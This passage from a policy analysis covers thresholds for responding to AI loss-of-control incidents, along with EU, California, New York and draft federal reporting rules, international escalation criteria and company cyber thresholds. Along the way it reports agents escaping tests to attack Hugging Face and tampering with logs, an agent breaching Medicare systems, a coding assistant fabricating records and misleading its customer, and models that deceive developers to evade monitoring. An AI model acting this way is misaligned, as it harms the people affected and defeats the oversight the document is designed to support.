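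In the Institute for Security and Technology's February interview, Tkeshelashvili said "the most dangerous scenario" is losing control too gradually to notice. But most of the institute's conditions depend on incidents, and a gradual loss might not produce any, since every AI system could be doing exactly what its owner asked.

But a trigger does not need a natural threshold. Countries set a voting age even though nobody becomes an adult at a particular moment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several things that governments could measure, including AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Workers' share of US national income has stayed near 60% for more than a century. A government could commit now to holding a public review if that share fell below, say, 50%.

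Such a trigger would be a convention, and people would argue about it. Labour's share could fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that many of these systems have no outside standard to measure against. The remedy could also make things worse, because replacing lost wages with government payments gives people more money but makes them depend more on the state. Measures that keep people able to do important work themselves, such as regular practice at running a power grid without AI, avoid that dependence.

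The scenario is uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war, a financial crash or a serious AI accident could interrupt it, and might give people a chance to change course. But a government cannot count on such an interruption, so the possibility is a weak reason to put off measuring.

### False alarms and harmful shutdowns

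Early triggers will produce false alarms. If the loss is 20 times the cost of acting, the rule justifies a response even when 19 of every 20 alarms are false. Few officials would keep their jobs after ordering 19 unnecessary shutdowns, and the public would probably stop heeding the warnings well before then, as it did with the colour-coded terrorism alert.

The calculation should include trust lost through false alarms, because a trigger that is too sensitive can make later warnings less effective. If only half of companies obey the next order because of past false alarms, the order avoids roughly half as much loss, so the alarm needs a 10% chance of being real, instead of 5%, to justify the order.

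The best way to handle the risk of false alarms is to start with measures that cause little disruption. An early trigger can require a company to preserve its logs, assign someone to watch the agent, or suspend its internet access for a day. If the alarm is false, little harm is done and officials can explain what they checked. More disruptive measures should require stronger evidence.

*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) similarly describes precaution as paying a premium to freeze the present situation while new information arrives. In an AI incident, freezing usually means isolating the system and keeping it intact. Deleting the model or wiping the servers is irreversible and can destroy the evidence investigators need to find the cause, even though it may feel safer.

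Shutdowns can also do serious harm, especially where hospitals or food suppliers depend on the system. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong rule against creating any risk is "literally paralyzing", because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. An official who follows such a rule can neither leave a dangerous AI system running nor switch it off.

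This is a good argument against automatic shutdowns at the first sign of trouble, but it doesn't justify waiting, because late measures are usually more harmful. 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan* is a second-hand account of an analysis of last resorts against a rogue AI that has spread around the world. It mentions shutting down the internet and setting off a nuclear explosion whose electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics. Disconnecting 51 computers could cause real hardship to the people who use them, but far less than either of those measures.

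### What a timely response requires

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, is the most detailed government-facing study of this problem. It found no agreement on which warning signs matter most and no clear thresholds for when an incident should set off an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. IST's scale, published seven months later, sets out levels but does not assign an action to each.

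The RAND recommendations cover detection, escalation and containment. Each of these stages adds to the delay in the toy model, so the recommendations are also ways to shorten that delay.

| Stage | Source of delay | What Somani and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Nobody recognises the signs, or only the developer can see them | A shared definition and criteria; better tests; sharing information, including on who has large amounts of computing power |
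| Escalation | Staff do not know whom to tell, or have reasons not to | Set procedures and regular exercises; possible mandatory reporting; protection for whistleblowers |
| Containment | Responders have to invent their methods during the incident | Containment measures prepared in advance that are fast and flexible |

In the Medicare case, most of the known delay came from detection and escalation, which faster containment would not have shortened.

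Shortening the delay can help more than adding responders. In the toy model, cutting it from five days to one raises the latest trigger from 51 copies to 204 and gives officials four more days. They would have to quadruple the number of copies they remove each day to gain as much time. Detection is probably the best place to start, because better monitoring also reduces false alarms, while faster escalation alone may spread them.

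When an incident crosses borders, negotiation adds further delay. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that international organisations should prepare protocols that they can activate without waiting for states to reach consensus. It suggests extending the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to market shocks caused by AI. Some national planning has begun. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025.

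No trigger will help in the scenarios that Gruetzemacher classes as impossible. Governments there would have to pay for safeguards such as his power plant switches without any warning sign, and justify the expense only by the size of the possible loss.

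## How current laws grade AI incidents

The EU, California and New York have written rules about which AI incidents companies must report. Each law describes those incidents, and an event either meets the description or doesn't. None of the laws uses severity levels. The table compares the rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | What it covers | Levels or cut-off | Deadline | Mentions irreversibility | Applies now |
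|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Harm from high-risk AI systems | One cut-off, "serious incident" | 2, 10 or 15 days | Yes, for critical infrastructure | Not in practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice | Harm linked to the most powerful general-purpose models | Same cut-off | "Without undue delay", in the Act's words | Yes, through the same definition | Yes |
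| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | One cut-off | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | No | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same incidents as California | One cut-off | None is running yet | No | From January 2027 |

The EU's definition of a serious incident resembles the OECD's list of harms but sets a higher threshold. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

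Article 73 gives a company at most two days to report an irreversible disruption of infrastructure, ten to report a death and 15 to report most other serious harm. These deadlines don't rank incidents by severity, since a company would have to report a wrecked substation that hurt nobody sooner than an AI system that killed 1,000 people in one country. They make more sense as a rough guide to urgency, because a country that has lost a substation must start replacing it at once.

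### Which duties apply in December 2026

Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, including many used for recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty. The EU then postponed its high-risk rules through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Until then, Article 73 should apply to almost no systems. The marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the definition of a serious incident did not change.

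The postponement does not cover Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most powerful ones. Their developers must track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office. They can follow Commitment 9 of the EU's Code of Practice for these models to help show that they comply.

This duty depends on a definition of "serious incident" that fits models badly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the Act originally dealt only with AI systems built for a specific purpose. Legislators added rules for models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but never adapted the definition. A model that copies itself to an outside server does not clearly meet it, even if nobody can find the copy, because the model has not yet killed anyone or damaged anything.

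The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. The Medicare agent was internal, and OpenAI did not intend to release the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If either had done the same thing in Europe, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not apply. A regulator might answer that the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase fits a planned trial better than an agent that has escaped from a test.

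California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January. Until then, a developer may have to report an incident to California but not to New York.

### "Serious and irreversible disruption"

The Act does not explain when a disruption is serious or irreversible. The fullest official explanation is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (September 2025). It treats a disruption as serious if, for example, it might lead to an imminent threat to life, destroys key infrastructure or disrupts social and economic activity. The last example could include a long train delay.

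Irreversibility therefore does most of the work. The Commission's draft tells companies to consider whether:

- someone has to rebuild physical infrastructure or replace specialised equipment that is not readily available
- water, soil or air is contaminated
- essential records, such as patient data, are lost and nobody can reliably reconstruct them
- a critical site, such as a power substation, is permanently out of action and would take years to repair or replace
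- a satellite is lost and a replacement would take years.

People could eventually repair most of these losses, so "irreversible" here means very slow or very difficult to repair. This is close to the "extremely costly" part of Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, but the Commission gives examples that a company can check.

The examples all concern the infrastructure rather than the AI, which also settles a question that IST left open. Suppose an agent keeps interrupting a city's water supply for an hour at a time and nobody can shut it down. Each interruption is easy to reverse, so a company could argue that the incident does not qualify, even though people have lost control of the agent. Yet the incident does qualify if a faulty program that people still control burns out the only pump of its kind.

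A company may not know within two days whether a loss is permanent. Engineers might need a week to find out whether a hospital's backup records are intact, for example. The Commission says the company should send an initial report if it is still unclear whether the loss is permanent. This rule is sensible, and it makes the duty to report depend less on the outcome, because doubt is enough to require a report.

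But the reports are too slow to warn of a spreading system in time. A company has up to 15 days to report, and the national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, so the response could come on day 22. In the toy model of uncontrolled copies, responders can no longer catch up after about 16 days.

The company must also investigate without altering the AI system in a way that could hide the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. The Commission's draft gives software updates and changes to log files as examples of such alterations. The rule protects evidence that responders need to restore the system safely, but it may tempt a company to delay a repair while it works out whom to notify.

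The infrastructure category will probably matter less than its wording suggests. If another EU law already requires equivalent reports, many high-risk systems need an AI Act report only for breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission applies this exception to AI used in digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, which are the obvious places for an irreversible disruption. For example, if an AI system destroyed a substation, the incident would be reported under other laws, and the AI Act would require a report only if the system had also breached fundamental rights, such as by cutting power to poor districts beforehand.

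The other laws are generally stricter. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, an organisation that provides an essential service must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. An incident counts as significant if it could cause severe disruption, even if the disruption is reversible.

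*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) also criticises the draft for assuming that an incident involves a single AI system and a single event. It cites German petrol stations whose pricing algorithms reacted to one another and raised prices without an agreement between the owners. It also describes a cyberattack in which the attackers split the work into tasks for Anthropic's model that each looked innocent. In cases like these, each company could truthfully report that its system did nothing serious.

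The draft covers some indirect causes, such as an AI system misreading a scan and leading a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, but it has no rule for adding up small harms from many systems.

### California's 50 people and billion dollars

California's law covers "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

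1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. People lose control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce the behaviour.

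The definition of catastrophic risk includes the well-known thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds affect the second and fourth kinds of incident. The first and third require only a single injury.

The figures are a political compromise. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 deaths, and an earlier version of RAISE set it at 100 deaths or serious injuries. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds cut-offs of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion across current US bills. Lowering the threshold from 100 victims to 50 without changing the dollar figure doubled the implied value per victim, from $10 million to $20 million. The two thresholds also fall at different levels on the MIT harm scale, where 51 deaths are Level 3 and a loss of just over $1 billion is Level 4.

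None of the four definitions mentions irreversibility. Under the first, the theft of a dangerous model's weights becomes reportable only when someone is hurt, even if the developer cannot recover the copies.

The fourth kind is the only one that can work as a warning, because it does not require any harm. It is also narrow. It covers only deception of the developer, so it excludes the coding assistant that created thousands of fake records and misled its customer. The agents that tried to tamper with logs during the Hugging Face attack fit the definition better. They were taking a test of hacking ability, which is not obviously a test "designed to elicit" deception, so the exception might not apply. But OpenAI, which would have an interest in the answer, would be the first to judge whether the behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

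Based on the public facts, the Medicare breach is not a critical safety incident under any of the four definitions. It hurt nobody, and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI.

Sidhu and colleagues report that New York's final RAISE Act replaced its own definition, which depended on critical harm, with California's. A developer will therefore be able to analyse an incident once for both states, but any gap in the definition will also exist in both.

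### The same figures in a federal bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI bill, known as AEGIS, that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft uses the figures in California's SB 53 to help determine when the government may stop a model, whereas SB 53 uses them to help determine what a developer must report.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that to block a model under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) also lists automated AI research that makes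 those dangers worse, and reports that the department would have to explain why a less restrictive measure would not be enough.

The bill's test is based on risk, so the government could act before 50 people die. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed AI incident has caused widespread deaths or a billion dollars in damage, but the lack of such an incident alone would not prevent a court from blocking a model.

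The more important change is the word "imminent". Anthropic's June policy framework (2026) had recommended a definition of catastrophic risk that followed state law and covered any "foreseeable and material" risk. A model that could plausibly help someone build a biological weapon next year poses a material risk, but it is hard to prove that the danger is imminent. Proof that an irreversible loss is imminent may come after the last good chance to prevent it.

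Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports his objection that the court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public, but would not be told to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make such orders harder to get than under existing law, partly because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.

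Calvin's first objection is strong. The rule in the previous section compares the expected loss (p × L) with the cost of acting (C), but the draft tells the judge to weigh only C. The department does have to prove a large risk before the judge considers anything else. But a risk of 60 deaths and a risk of 60 million would both pass that test, and the draft doesn't tell the judge to treat the second as a better reason to act.

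Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied two days after the leak that the company had taken the figures directly from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". He said the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and he promised to revise the wording that would override state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a critical post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the reply at length.

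Thezvi argues that the Hugging Face attack would not trigger anything under these figures, although any reasonable person would want a company to report it. This seems right about blocking a model but wrong about reporting. According to Cimino, the draft requires a report whenever a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did both. The draft is better than SB 53 here because a company would have to report the escape even if no one was injured. The draft would also let a court halt a model that a developer uses only internally, which could matter for cases like the Medicare agent.

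Anthropic has a reason to want a judge involved, because the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A court hearing would protect developers from arbitrary orders. It would also take time, and thezvi would prefer to let the government suspend a model first and let the developer challenge the order afterwards. Suspending first is safer when the possible loss is permanent, because a developer can usually recover from a wrongful suspension of a few days.

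Two House members, one from each party, introduced the main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders, according to Exame. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that companies would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and that three of the four kinds of incident do not require harm. Neither bill is law, but both would replace incident reporting under SB 53 and RAISE, so a developer could face a third set of definitions before New York's has been in use for long.

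### One hospital outage under every rule

Suppose an AI agent disables the scheduling systems of hospitals in three cities for two days. Nobody is known to have died, and losses total $200 million. The agent runs on a large developer's general-purpose model, and it accessed the hospitals' systems without permission. Staff eventually restore every appointment. The table assumes that the cities are within each law's territory.

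| Rule | Must the AI company report it? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Not in December 2026. Once the duty applies, within 15 days if the system is high-risk and a patient suffered serious harm | Patient records that nobody can reconstruct would shorten the deadline to two days |
| EU, Article 55 | Probably, if a patient suffered serious harm | No serious harm to any patient |
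| California, SB 53 | No, on the known facts | One injury caused by loss of control of the agent |
| New York, RAISE | No, because it has not started | The date: from January, the answer is the same as in California |
| AEGIS draft | Not law, but it would probably require a report | An agent that stayed within its permitted systems |

The outage is serious by the Commission's standards but not irreversible, because the schedules came back, so its classification under EU law depends on whether patients were harmed. The Commission's draft counts a longer hospital stay as serious harm to health, even if the AI system causes it only indirectly. Two days of cancelled operations in three cities have very likely kept at least one patient in hospital longer. The Commission wrote the draft for Article 73, but Article 55 relies on the same definition, so the AI Office could reasonably interpret it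 the same way there.

The company might avoid Article 73 by arguing that its agent is not high-risk. Some AI systems are high-risk because they are "safety components". The introduction to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that a system intended solely for service efficiency or automation has no safety function, and booking appointments sounds like service efficiency. A regulator could respond that the definition itself also includes components whose failure endangers people's health. Both positions are plausible, and which one prevails could decide whether the authorities receive a report under that article.

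In California, a longer hospital stay counts only if it involves a bodily injury and people had lost control of the agent. The outage could qualify under the third definition if a patient's appendix burst while she waited for a postponed operation. The developer would then have to decide whether it had lost control of its agent or merely failed to notice what the agent was doing.

The $200 million loss does not decide any of these answers. It is a fifth of California's $1 billion threshold, and it probably does not count as serious harm to property under EU law, because that category covers damaged things and this loss is income from cancelled operations. On the MIT harm scale, the same loss would put the outage at Level 4 of 5. If the agent had disabled hospitals in 16 cities at the same cost per city, the total would be about $1.07 billion, which could exceed California's threshold if officials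 treated the 16 failures as one incident and the lost income as damage.

European authorities would probably hear about the outage from the hospitals first. Larger hospitals generally fall under NIS2, so they would have to send a warning within 24 hours, even if they did not know that an AI agent was responsible. But a hospital can describe only what happened to its own systems, not what instructions the agent had, whether other copies are running or whether the developer can stop them.

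The answers could also change months later if a doctor linked a death in one of the cities to the outage. The EU's ten-day deadline would run from when the company became aware of the serious incident. The answer under California law could change from no to yes, even though nothing new had happened to the hospitals or the agent.

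## Whether regulators could share one severity vocabulary

The hospital outage in the previous section could be reportable in Brussels but not in Sacramento, even though officials in both places would be looking at the same facts. Regulators who wanted to close this gap could agree on any of the following:

- the same words, so that all of them use terms such as "severe" or "Level 4"
- the same criteria, so that all of them would put a given event at the same level
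- the same duties, so that a given level requires the same report or response everywhere.

Sharing only the names of severity levels would achieve little, because two regulators could use the same name for different events. Harm scales already differ in what they call a single death. Shared criteria, such as the definition New York took from California, are more useful. Shared duties would be the hardest to achieve because legislatures would have to change their laws.

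Nuclear regulators share criteria for rating severity, but they do not tie duties to the ratings. A 1986 convention requires a country to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency of any accident whose radiation could cross a border, even if the accident is minor at home. The severity scale came four years later. National officers assign the ratings, which do not affect a country's duty to notify.

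### One description, several legal answers

A shared description of the hospital outage would state what the agent did, which services the hospitals lost and for how long, and what staff restored. A European official and a Californian official would then each apply their own law to those facts, and neither would have to accept the other's conclusion. If a doctor later linked a death to the outage, correcting the shared description once would give both officials the new information.

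This arrangement fits a distinction that Sidhu and colleagues draw between legal definitions and classification systems. Conflicting legal definitions cause friction because they determine what companies must do, but several classification systems can coexist because each records something different, such as why an AI system failed or whom it harmed.

A crosswalk is a table that translates the categories of one scheme into those of another. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a model that could help people build biological weapons. They have not used it yet, and the developer cannot recover the copies.

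| Scheme | Nearest category | What the category leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OECD terms | Hazard | That nobody can recover the copies |
| MIT harm scale | Level 1, if the rater counts only harm so far | How bad the harm could become |
| IST warning scale | None, because people misbehaved and the AI system did not | The theft |
| EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident | No clear match until harm occurs | The theft |
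| California's SB 53 | None until someone dies or is injured | The theft |

Translating a level back into a legal category can also introduce errors. A single death is a serious incident in the EU and Level 3 on the MIT scale, but Level 3 also includes a $2 million fraud, which may not be a serious incident. An official who translated "Level 3" back to "serious" could wrongly conclude that the fraud triggers a legal duty. Each entry in a crosswalk should therefore state whether the match is exact, partial or missing, and officials should keep the original facts next to the translated level.

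### When to involve other countries

In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to define when a government should contact other governments about an incident, which a crosswalk does not establish. They collected 27 possible considerations from AI laws, incident databases and fields such as finance and health, then reduced them to eight criteria. An official works through the criteria in order and reaches one of three outcomes: escalate, which mobilises an international response; alert, which sends information or offers help; or discard, which means no international action is needed.

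| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI's role | Was an AI system a cause, and how sure is the assessor? | Discard if AI was clearly not involved |
| 2. Scope | Does the system belong to an excluded field, such as defence? | The study proposes no exclusions |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Has AI given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction? Has someone taken a dangerous model's weights, without confirmed containment? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can correct or stop the system? | Escalate if any answer is yes |
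| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a cause with a recent one? | Assess the incidents as a group |
| 5. Severity | Has any kind of harm reached Level 4 or 5 on the MIT scale? | Escalate |
| 6. Spread | Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading across borders? | Escalate, or alert if the spreading harm is reversible and containing it needs no action abroad |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent harm in one country have consequences for others? | Escalate |
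| 8. Near miss | Did people narrowly avoid Level 4 or 5 harm, from a failure that could affect other developers or countries? | Alert |

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented incidents. They also changed details of each incident, such as the number of countries affected or whether the developer's data was available, to find where the outcome would change.

| Outcome | Incidents |
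|---|---|
| Escalate | State-backed hackers' use of Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage; mass production of sexualised deepfakes with xAI's Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence; Russian-linked websites that planted disinformation in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
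| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India in which AI's role was unconfirmed; the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert police before a school shooting in Canada |

The test exposed gaps, but it is weak evidence that other assessors would reach the same results. The people who wrote the criteria also applied them, and their paper is inconsistent about two of the cases. They discarded the military case because of an exclusion for defence, although the second criterion has no exclusions. They also give two explanations for escalating the deepfake case. In one passage they write that it met the severity criterion once they added the harms together, and in another that it never reached Level 4 and was escalated because the harm crossed borders.

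Some of the criteria are also too broad. The sixth escalates any confirmed harm in two countries, however minor, so a recipe chatbot that gave one person in France and one in Spain a stomach ache would trigger an international response. The third escalates any incident in which the developer cannot confirm that it can stop the system, so even the translation model that nobody can recall would qualify. Both need a minimum level of actual or potential harm.

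The criteria would probably produce an alert for the Medicare breach. The known harm was tiny, but an agent that had gone on to access personal records could have exposed the data of more than a million people, which is Level 4. Other companies' agents have also broken into real systems. But the outcome would change to escalation if an assessor grouped the breach with the Hugging Face attack, which followed within a month, and counted the agent's small test file as harm to Australia. The group would then include harm in two countries.

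### Three ways to miss an incident

From the comparison with existing laws, Gomez and colleagues identified three design patterns that can cause officials to miss or misclassify incidents: requiring confirmed harm, assessing each incident by itself, and using a legally worded threshold that nobody can test quickly.

The deepfake case shows that rating incidents separately can understate their combined severity. At the peak, users made about 6,700 images an hour. A rater might give each image Level 2 or 3, but Gomez and colleagues rate them together at Level 4 or 5. They propose grouping incidents that occur within about 30 days if they share a technical cause, 60 days if they share a setting or type of user, or 90 days if the same behaviour appears in different models. These windows are still too short for slow patterns. If agents from different companies caused similar break-ins once every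 four months, no two would fall in the same group. EU financial rules use a six-month window, which is long enough to group them.

Some harm has no separate incidents to group. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors such as signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Escalating whenever this harm exists would mean escalating constantly, but without any trigger, nobody will notice when it gets worse. A shorter version of the study treats this as a fourth pattern and suggests handling it as banks handle fraud, by measuring the normal rate and responding when it rises. Each company currently decides for itself what rate is normal.

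The legal-language problem comes from phrases such as the EU's "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". To apply this one, a company's engineers would have to know which obligations exist, what infringes each one and how an infringement would appear in their data. Gomez and colleagues recommend that regulators agree on measurable substitutes beforehand. For a recruitment system, one could be a sudden fall in the share of women it recommends for interview.

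### Why confirmed harm comes too late

Waiting for confirmed harm is tolerable when people can repair it, as when a bank recovers misdirected money. Reporting stolen model weights late will not recover the copies or bring back anyone the thieves have killed.

The developer may also never learn of the harm. It can detect that someone has copied the weights, but the injuries may happen months later in another country, where doctors and police have no reason to suspect an AI model. Suppose investigators have a 1 in 10 chance of tracing each injury to the stolen model. On average, ten people will have been hurt by the time the developer learns of the first case. Californian officials could therefore be waiting for information that the developer has no way to get.

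Gomez and colleagues would escalate without confirmed harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. The stolen weights meet all three conditions. The International Health Regulations offer a precedent by requiring countries to report any case of smallpox or SARS to the World Health Organization without waiting for an outbreak.

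A short list of triggers limits false alarms. The first step can be as mild as a confidential call between governments, which has few consequences if the thieves turn out to have copied a harmless file.

### What companies' cyber thresholds have in common

Companies grade models in their own vocabularies, so a regulator comparing developers would need to translate between those too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the capability thresholds for hacking at three leading companies.

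| Company and policy | Threshold for hacking ability |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, High | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical | Without human help, the model develops working attacks on many well-defended critical systems, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
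| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None |

Anterola and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single threshold describe roughly the same harm. The match is only partial, because OpenAI assesses what the model can do and Google DeepMind assesses how much harm would follow. A model that only a few vetted testers can use might meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's Critical level has no equivalent at either of the other companies, so a crosswalk should leave those cells empty.

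Every entry in such a table needs a version and a date. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy described dangerous hacking abilities but put off setting a threshold, and version 3.0 dropped the category. By April 2026 the policy had reached version 3.2, which Anterola and colleagues use for their comparison of biological risks.

The missing threshold had practical consequences in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI rated the model High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, but that result triggered no requirements under Anthropic's policy.

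### Turning ability into expected harm

To compare such thresholds, Anterola and colleagues translate a model's abilities into the harm that hackers could be expected to cause with it in a year. For each type of attack,

expected annual harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the total with AI minus the total without it.

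Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000, so the expected harm is $10 million. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm is $22.5 million, so the model adds $12.5 million. Anterola and colleagues then multiply the added harm by an exposure factor that depends on who can use the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can pay for access. If vetting customers reduced it to 0.1, the added harm would be $1.25 million.

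With their own figures, public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion of harm a year. To bring this below $1 billion, a company would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. That gives an auditor something definite to check, but the calculation needs several assumptions:

- Cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year. The range around this estimate runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.
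- The chosen numbers of attacks, success rates and costs are right. Anterola and colleagues picked the baseline values so that they would add up to $500 billion.
- Restrictions on access reduce harm by the assumed amount, for which nobody has good public data.
- Defenders gain nothing from AI. If AI halved the added harm from common crimes such as phishing, the total would fall to about $43.1 billion.
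- Different types of attack do not overlap, although stolen passwords often lead to ransomware.

Their most reliable conclusion is that public access exceeds $1 billion, which holds even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year. They are less sure whether access for vetted customers would stay below that figure.

The $1 billion comparison is also imprecise, because California's figure applies to a single incident, while $67.9 billion is a yearly total, about 73% of which comes from common crimes. A million frauds of $1,000 each add up to $1 billion, but each would rank at the lowest level of a harm scale. Expected annual harm is a measure of risk, so a shared severity vocabulary should record it separately, if at all.

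Under the minimum threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose, a model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the simulated attack at all under fixed test conditions, regardless of the dollar figures. To keep one lucky success from deciding the result, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, any success meets that requirement, even one in a thousand attempts, so the rule doesn't screen out lucky successes. Requiring a lower end above 5% would work better. Mythos Preview would exceed that, with a lower end of about 26%, but GPT-5.5 would not, at about 3%.

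### Objections to a shared vocabulary

Similar words can hide different anchors. For biological weapons, OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's lower threshold both describe significant help with known weapons. But OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, while the quoted Anthropic wording names no such baseline. Anthropic has also said that "many models already" meet its higher threshold if the wording is read literally, which is not how it meant the wording to be read. Regulators can reduce this problem by printing the anchor next to each word and grading the same example cases before they adopt the scale, so that they find any disagreements before an emergency.

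Governments will also press for ratings that suit them. A minister might want a low level for a domestic company and a high one for a foreign rival. Publishing the facts behind a rating makes this harder, because other governments can check whether the level follows from them. It also helps to keep legal duties separate from the overall level, as the nuclear convention does, so that a lower rating doesn't excuse anyone from reporting. Officials could still dispute the facts themselves.

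Letting companies rate themselves is a bigger problem for AI than for reactors. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers usually see the first signs of danger and have the least incentive to report them. A regulator can ask a company for observations, such as which safeguard failed and how many copies are running, and choose the level itself. International aviation rules encourage honest answers by directing accident investigators solely to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. AI regulators could similarly protect prompt and accurate reports while still punishing companies that conceal incidents.

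Turning a judgement into a number can create false precision. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6's success rate in the simulated attack as below 5% because it failed all ten attempts. But at the usual 95% confidence level, ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%. A shared record should therefore give ranges and state how sure the assessor is. Vague language would hide the same uncertainty and make it harder to correct. Summarising the escalation study in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend starting with imperfect working definitions and refining them through testing.

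The most serious objection is that regulators have different purposes. A privacy regulator needs to know how many records leaked, while an energy regulator needs to know how many hours the power was off. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that putting death, distress and damage to democracy on one scale involves value judgements, and that harms which are easy to count tend to get more attention. These problems are a good reason not to impose one overall level on everybody, but a much weaker argument against sharing the facts, because both regulators need to know what happened, whether it is spreading and whether anyone can stop it.

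### What a shared record should contain

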